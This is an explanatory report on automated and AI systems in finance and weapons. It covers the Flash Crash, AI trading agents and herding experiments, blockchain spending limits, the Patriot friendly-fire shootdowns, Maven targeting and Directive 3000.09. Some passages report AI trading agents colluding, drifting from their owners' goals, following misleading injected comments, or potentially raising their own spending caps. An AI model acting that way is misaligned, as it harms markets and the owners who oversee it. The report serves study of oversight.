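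In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the E-mini market. His program placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which gave a false impression of selling pressure. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year. He had switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, so his share of the blame remains uncertain.

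The regulators had access to trading records but took nearly five months to publish an explanation, and other experts continued to question it. A safeguard for the next crash therefore has to work before anyone knows the cause.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

Circuit breakers meet this requirement because they respond only to prices. The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but their lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow. The index fell just over 9% at its worst, so they did not halt trading.

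In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. Exchanges later replaced it with a system of price bands known as Limit Up-Limit Down. They began introducing the bands in April 2013, along with tighter market-wide circuit breakers:

| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for a larger company's shares | Orders more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
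| First market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15-minute pause |
| Second market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute pause |
| Third market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 20% | Market closes for the day |

The bands are wider for smaller companies, very cheap shares and some trading near the close. The first two market-wide halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point in the Flash Crash, so the newer rule would have stopped trading that afternoon.

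If a share has averaged $40 over the last five minutes, a 5% band allows trades only between $38 and $42. This prevents a sale at one cent, so the exchange doesn't have to cancel it afterwards. The price can still fall a long way because the band moves down with the average, but it falls more slowly, which gives other traders time to respond.

### How far firms use AI agents

Evidence from the UK suggests that few financial firms let AI agents trade by themselves. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). About 86% of firms used AI in some form, but autonomous trading was still limited, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*.

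Among the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and 22% had systems with conditional autonomy. Only 2% gave an agent broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Fewer than one in ten firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The American financial firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. These details come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and they described their own practices, so the percentages are approximate.

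However, firms may already rely on the same technology. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships they reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth. A faulty update from a major supplier could therefore affect many firms at once, including those where a person makes the final decision.

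### The Bank of England's position

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026 that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). If trading agents respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, they could make a stressed market more volatile. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' goals drifted from those their owners had set.

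Breeden, speaking about payments as well as trading, doubted that human approval could prevent this. She said it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had already told the Bank this method of control was under strain. Even when approval is practical, it may not be effective. Citigroup's trader clicked through hundreds of warnings in 2022. Approval also covers only one firm's orders at a time, so a trader who approves a reasonable sale cannot know that agents at fifty other firms are recommending the same one.

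Breeden suggested studying whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also suggested studying whether to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The Bank has not proposed a specific rule.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more concerned over time. Hall (2024) discussed the risks to financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech in Exeter. In October 2025 he told Members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns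 AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

In collusion, unlike a shared reaction, the programs settle into a pattern that benefits all of them at other traders' expense. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school in which programs did this without communicating, by responding repeatedly to each other's trades.

The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject on 26 November in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It wrote that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. It also warned that common technologies and suppliers were tying the financial system more closely together. According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is limited so far, but wants safeguards to keep pace as firms give agents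 more authority. The committee noted that harm could occur even if every agent worked as intended, as most of the trading programs did in 2010.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

In finance, herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other investors. It can inflate a bubble or turn a small fall into a crash. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve tested whether AI agents herd. They took an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals in London and repeated it with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

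Each round had eight traders and one asset, worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see the earlier trades and received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Before learning who would trade next, each participant stated what they would do with a favorable hint and with an unfavorable one. Someone who would buy in either case after a run of purchases was herding.

The AI agents followed their own hints more often than the professionals did:

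| Version of the experiment | Professionals | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying never pays | 46% | 61% |
| Copying sometimes pays | 51% | 97% |

Across these versions, people ignored their hints in around 20% of decisions, trading the same way whatever the hint was. AI agents did so in 0–9% of decisions, and in those cases they traded against the crowd.

The AI agents relied too much on their own hints. In the second version, the price moves slowly because the formula that sets it assumes only a 15% chance that something has happened to change the asset's value, while traders who receive a hint know that something has. After two purchases, the price would be about 58. The next trader, even with a bad hint, could infer that the first two probably had good hints and that the asset was worth about 69, so buying would be profitable. The agents never herded in this version, although herding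 would have been profitable in more than a third of cases.

Hansen and Lee then changed the instructions to tell the agents when herding would be profitable. The agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Giving an agent the role of a professional trader trained to maximise profit was not enough to produce this change without explicit guidance about when to copy others. Hansen and Lee regard that guidance as a stand-in for the training that a financial firm would probably give its agents, so the reassuring result for models without such training may not last once firms use them for profit.

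When Hansen and Lee used red for a good hint and green for a bad one, the models also traded the wrong way on both hints in about a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was largely unaffected. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Correlated behaviour in more capable models

In September 2026, Jillian Ross, Eric So, Zoe De Simone, Charles Pozniak and Andrew Lo reported a more worrying result in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They divided each agent's trading into two parts. One pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and the other is everything else, such as reactions to recent trends or news. These other reactions tend to cancel out in a large market if they are unrelated across agents, but they add up if they are similar.

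Let σ² be the variance of one agent's reactions, a measure of how widely they spread, and let ρ be the average correlation between agents. With N agents, the variance of the average reaction is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of agents, N, grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. The average of 100 such models would therefore have a variance of about 0.0101, about half that of one model, compared with 0.0002 if the models were independent.

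To measure the correlation, the team gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and ran each scenario five times. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and general capability and company together explained roughly half of the variation between pairs. Coming from the same company had no significant effect on how alike two models were. Regulators therefore could not get more variety just by asking banks to use different AI suppliers.

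The link with capability may be less certain than the statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so were not independent observations. Similar reactions are also not necessarily mistakes, since two good analysts may reach the same sensible reading of the same news.

The team then simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one AI model. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were AI agents, the price was off by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on which model was used.

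In a further test, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments, 68% of orders did so for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

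The comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether they would follow bad instructions. The simulation also had only one asset and three runs per setting. It still shows how agents that steady a market with good information can disrupt it when given bad information.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the information the agents received. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint, whereas Ross and colleagues gave all the agents the same commentary. In both experiments, the agents relied heavily on what they were given. If eight traders each follow an independent hint that is right 70% of the time, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.3^8, or about one in 15,000. If they all follow the same hint, the chance is 30%.

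The two teams also measured different things. Agents can act alike without herding if they reach the same conclusion separately. This distinction matters less for financial stability than in psychology, because a wave of selling has the same effect on prices either way.

Other experiments fit this explanation. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes simulated markets in which people usually produce bubbles. AI agents kept prices near the asset's true value, but their results varied less than people's. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites a study in which models copied the analysts' ratings they were shown. In another study it cites, with up to 1,000 agents, optimistic beliefs spread and produced bubbles.

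Real trading firms have some private information, but they also read the same news and buy many of the same forecasts. It is unknown which effect would be stronger, and none of the studies in the survey measured herding among AI agents in live markets.

Project Logos may provide better evidence. In this joint project, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. They will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike, according to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The BIS announced the project in June 2026 without any results, and the work was still under way in late November.

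In April the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and said its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Project Logos simulation should help test for herding. But portfolio managers decide what to hold over days or months, so the simulation may reveal less about a crash that lasts a few minutes.

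### The drawbacks of halts

A halt stops investors from selling the shares even when they need the cash, as when a fund has to return money to its investors that day or a trader has to repay a loan. They may instead sell something that is still trading, which spreads the selling pressure to another market.

Traders who expect a halt also have a reason to sell before it begins. Suppose a trader sees a 50% chance of a halt and expects that, if there is one, the price will fall another 4% before trading resumes. Waiting then costs 2% on average, so it makes sense to sell at once at a price up to 2% lower. If many traders do this, their selling triggers the halt.

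In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if a major share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days of use. The two thresholds were so close that traders had little reason to wait after the first pause. American markets have a wider gap, between 7% and 13%. The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them.

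Pausing trading in only some securities can make others harder to value. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in more than 470 shares and funds. Dealers struggled to value funds that held paused shares, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

AI agents could make these problems worse because they can continuously calculate the distance to a threshold and act on it within seconds. A pause may also do little to change their decisions. If a false report has led many agents to sell, they will still try to sell 15 minutes later unless someone corrects the report or changes their instructions. Firms would therefore need staff who could use the pause to check what their agents were reading.

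A stop aimed only at faulty AI would let everyone else keep trading, but exchanges would need to know which orders came from which model. Switching off a widely used model could also remove buyers. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, agents with good information brought prices back to their proper level. Firms that lost their agents mid-crash would have to manage their positions some other way.

### Transfers that nobody can cancel

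Exchanges could cancel trades after the Flash Crash partly because agreeing a share trade and completing it are separate steps. In 2010, American buyers and sellers exchanged the money and shares three business days after the trade, and the interval is now one day. During that interval, the exchange can void the trade before money or shares are transferred. Even afterwards, it knows who the parties are and has authority over its members.

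A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain without a central operator. On a public one such as Bitcoin's, a payment becomes practically irreversible after about an hour. No authority can recall it, and only the new holder of the coins can return them. Public blockchains are designed this way so that people who don't trust each other can trade without a bank.

Much cryptocurrency trading takes place on exchanges that keep their own accounts and can still correct errors. In June 2011 an intruder's sales drove the price of bitcoin on the Mt. Gox exchange down to one cent. The exchange was able to cancel the trades because they were only entries in its own books. It could not take back coins that had already been sent to an outside address.

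In rare cases, a transfer can be reversed or the money frozen on the blockchain itself. In June 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. The fund's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write new software that returned it, and most users adopted the change. A minority objected to rewriting the record and kept the old version running as a separate currency. Some companies that issue digital dollars can also freeze them at a particular address, but only if they act before the holder exchanges them.

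If an AI agent controls a blockchain account directly, the limits have to apply before each transfer. The owner can require a second key, held by a person, for payments above a certain size, or impose a delay during which someone can cancel. A spending cap also works. An agent with access to $10 million but a limit of $50,000 a day could lose at most $150,000 over an unmonitored three-day weekend. The software that enforces the cap must be outside the agent's control, because an agent that could raise its own limit could empty the account in a single transfer.

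## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: automated defence and friendly fire

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One battery destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. The two accidents still matter for AI weapons because they happened even though trained people were supervising the system and had the power to stop it. American forces now use AI to help choose targets, and people involved in the inquiry into a 2026 strike on an Iranian school have described a similar over-reliance on software.

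### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the crew authorises it (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew intervenes (a human on the loop).

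John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and misclassification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

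That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for people to direct every step of the defence. The Army became very confident in the automatic mode. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but the Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

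The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributory factors that the RAF's board of inquiry found. Several concern identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft automatically replies.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them |
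| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Flight routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
| The crew's judgement | Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system |

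Some of these failures were connected. Because its own equipment had not yet arrived, the battery reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and the board thought this might have made it harder to get the IFF codes. The late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards. The delay also left the crew without a wider picture of the air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado.

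The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

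### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before each shot. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready.

Ten days later, two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. These reports made the operators at all three sites increasingly confident that they were tracking a missile, and the command centre ordered two launches, according to the military's official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

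Hawley gives a different account of the last steps, in which radar interference had created a false track of a missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the supposed missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

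The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. If Hawley's is right, nobody decided to fire, and the standby order gave a preparatory command the effect of a launch order. If the official summary is right, the operators relied too much on the agreement between reports. Suppose that each of two radars shows a false missile on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one on the same day only once in 10,000 days. If the same interference affects both, that could happen once in a hundred days.

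Crews can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but this kind of kill switch was of little use to people who believed that the target was a missile. An Army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, because the officer had done what the Army trained people to do. The military took no disciplinary action.

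### Rare errors and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over 30 days, and about 60 Patriot batteries were in the area. The batteries may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

By the formula for repeated use, if each observation had an independent one in a million chance of causing a shootdown, the chance of at least one in three million observations would be about 95%:

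1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.95.

Real observations are not independent, since an aircraft with broken IFF equipment answers none of the batteries that query it, so it may be better to count flights. To keep the chance of any shootdown in 41,000 flights below 5%, the error rate would have had to be under about one in 800,000 flights. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 2.4 million flights without an error.

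Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, so friendly flights outnumbered real threats by more than 4,000 to one. If the software misclassified just one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile, half of its missile warnings would be false, and a crew trained to believe every warning would not have known.

The Science Board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed "very poorly". Many training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

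### Automation bias and the human in the loop

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement even when they could check it or have reason to doubt it. Hawley considers unwarranted trust in the system a major cause of the shootdowns. Long periods without a failure increase this trust, because operators see less and less reason to check.

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are poor at watching a machine that usually works, need time to understand an unusual situation before they can act, and lose skills they no longer practise.

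The Patriot crew considered the shot before firing on the Tornado, which is evidence against the common claim that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard. Human approval adds safety only if the person can catch errors that the software misses. Suppose the software wrongly classifies one track in 1,000 as hostile. If a person with separate information catches nine in ten of those errors, one track in 10,000 leads to a mistaken shot. If the person sees only what the software displays, the rate may stay close to one in 1,000.

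Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, goes further in Military Times, arguing that it is a design failure to give a person no job except approving a machine's actions. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that relied on operators to confirm treatment. It stopped so often for unexplained errors that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

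Dickerson thinks the illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because it creates false confidence. That seems too strong as a general rule. Removing the operator would not have made the Therac-25 safer, and a Patriot crew with working communications might well have saved the Tornado. His argument applies best where an organisation uses the operator's presence as an excuse not to fix the machine's faults.

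The problem also extends beyond Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, examines these shootdowns alongside those of three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) attributes much of the responsibility for the Patriot accidents to choices that contractors and procurement officials made long before the war, with little input from the soldiers who would use the system. By the time users test such a system, it is often too late to change its basic design. If Ding is right, better crew training can make up for only part of the problem.

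### The case for automatic fire

Patriot was successful against real missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. The Science Board counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower system might have let some of them through.

A single missed missile can kill many people. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud, which hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. That is more than nine times as many people as the 2003 shootdowns killed. However, a timing error in the software caused the failure, so it is better evidence of the harm a missed missile can do than of the danger of human delay. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting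 it.

Speed matters most in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together. If 20 came within a minute and a crew took ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals would take over three minutes. Despite his criticisms, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high degree of automation, and warns that operators who trust a system too little can also cause harm.

The problem in 2003 was that Patriot was set up for a heavy missile attack that never came. In principle, a crew could require approval for every shot while many friendly aircraft are flying, and switch to automatic fire when many missiles approach. But Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence a decision, and someone would still have to choose the right moment to switch.

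Some safeguards reduce the danger to friendly crews without delaying the response to a real missile. These include reliable IFF equipment, good communications and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### What changed after the shootdowns

The quickest response came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in the campaign and therefore shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley points out that asking for permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, and the rule was never tested.

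Both countries also recommended lasting changes. The British wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a ground controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the British recommendations. The US Defense Science Board called for repairs to IFF, better links between air defence systems, and new software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

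By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of decisions to fire, taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and included situations like those of 2003 in their exercises. These changes probably helped, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley reported that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still left Patriot jobs before becoming really proficient.

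### AI and the strike on a school in Minab

AI-assisted targeting gives people a list of suggested targets instead of firing by itself. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, developed by the software company Palantir. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it combines intelligence from many sources, and US officials said they relied on it in the 2026 war against Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

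On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was American and had killed 157 people, including 123 children. Other counts are higher, up to about 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The most detailed account of the AI's part comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted these recommendations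 too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

This account is credible but unconfirmed. The Pentagon assigned its inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published the findings or announced when it would.

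Claims about the AI's part differ in how well the public evidence supports them:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The US military used Maven to help choose targets in Iran | Senior officials have said so |
| Maven recommended the school site | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| A person made the final decision | Bloomberg's description of the process, and the opinion of the retired general David Petraeus |
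| The software ordered or carried out the strike | None in Bloomberg's report |

Some early reports focused on Anthropic's Claude. A military programmer told a local news site that the Pentagon had built a Claude-based system into many important decisions. According to Defense One (2026), this is a misleading picture of Claude's role at Central Command, where it is one part of the larger Maven system. Claude's use within Maven doesn't establish that it played any part in recommending the school.

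Other sources blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the military missed the note. People were evidently responsible for the outdated record, but if Bloomberg's sources are right, the software also contributed by turning that record into a recommendation that staff were inclined to trust.

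Mistaken strikes of this kind also happen without AI. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. AI most clearly changes the pace. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the time needed to compile a target list from hours to minutes. If one record in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian site as military, a list of 2,000 targets would have an 86% chance of including at least one such site. Compiling the list faster would not change that chance, but it would leave staff less time to find the error.

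Here the argument for speed is much weaker than it was for Patriot. A battery crew may have only a minute before a missile hits them, but a school building stays in place, so there is time to check it. Ten analysts spending five minutes on each site could check 300 fixed sites against recent images in two and a half hours. Commanders may want to strike many targets at once to achieve surprise, but they can usually do these checks before the war begins.

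### Other evidence on AI-assisted targeting

The American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 are a smaller case with firmer evidence that AI was involved. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said publicly that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. There were reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. This evidence does not show that AI caused the casualty.

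Figures on Maven's accuracy can also mislead. Air Force Times reported that Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, suggested Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. These figures are old for a fast-changing technology. They also measure object recognition, while the reported error at Minab concerned what a building was used for, and software that recognised every object correctly could still have relied on a wrong database entry.

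Supporters of military AI hope that it will reduce civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven had reduced them and reported that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived. The timing alone can't prove that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes also affect how many civilians die.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Some targeting experts favour automatically comparing military databases with public services such as Google Maps and flagging discrepancies for a person to review. This could catch errors in the databases, but staff might also take the absence of a flag as proof that a site is military, and a small school may not appear on any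 map.

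## Rules on human control of weapons: the US directive, the Geneva conference and nuclear launch

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every shot. No international treaty deals specifically with such weapons. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva put off deciding whether there should be one and gave a group of experts until 2028 to draft a text. Several governments have gone further on nuclear weapons and promised that humans will decide whether to use them. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has also raised the question of who may correct an AI model, or switch it off, once an army depends on it.

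### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

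That phrase lets a commander exercise judgement beforehand, by choosing the weapon, place and time, and then leave the software to find the target. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the reissue that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the 2023 text did not change this. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgement varies with the circumstances.

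Developers must test each weapon realistically, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a mobile radar somewhere in a ten-kilometre square within 30 minutes. If the drone hasn't found a radar by then, it must end the attack or contact its operator, and if the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only end the attack.

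This safeguard takes effect before the harm, but it works only if the weapon detects that something has gone wrong. In 2003, Patriot software misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile and gave the crew no sign of the error. A weapon with the same fault could attack the wrong target while staying within all its limits.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The officials must repeat the review if changes to a later version's algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside the original approval. That makes sense for AI, because retraining can change how a model behaves, but a major correction could take far longer than a software update to a car.

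The need for a review depends on how the military intends to use the weapon:

| System | Who picks the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or mass attack | Software, while an operator watches | No, if the targets are equipment |
| Most other autonomous weapons | Software | Yes, twice |
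| Software that only recommends targets | Staff, using the software's suggestions | Apparently outside the directive |

Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for defensive weapons, which covers attacks on equipment but not on people. That limit does little to protect people when the software misclassifies a target. In 2003, a Patriot battery identified an aircraft with two people aboard as a missile.

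### What the directive leaves open

The directive covers only systems that are themselves weapons, so it probably does not cover the Maven targeting software. If it doesn't, Maven needed no senior review under the directive before it reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. Just Security notes that AI now automates or advises on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon, and calls for the Pentagon's definitions to take account of this.

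The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also unclear in some cases. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or whether the operator's choice of target no longer applies. If they may, they could attack vehicles that nobody has looked at since the operator chose the target.

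Some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of how the military uses them. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The military could remove that step by changing its procedures, without modifying the drone.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also wants the Pentagon to conduct its reviews openly and limit its use of waivers, which let weapons skip the senior review. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict these reviews are, because a weapon that fails one is unlikely to appear in public.

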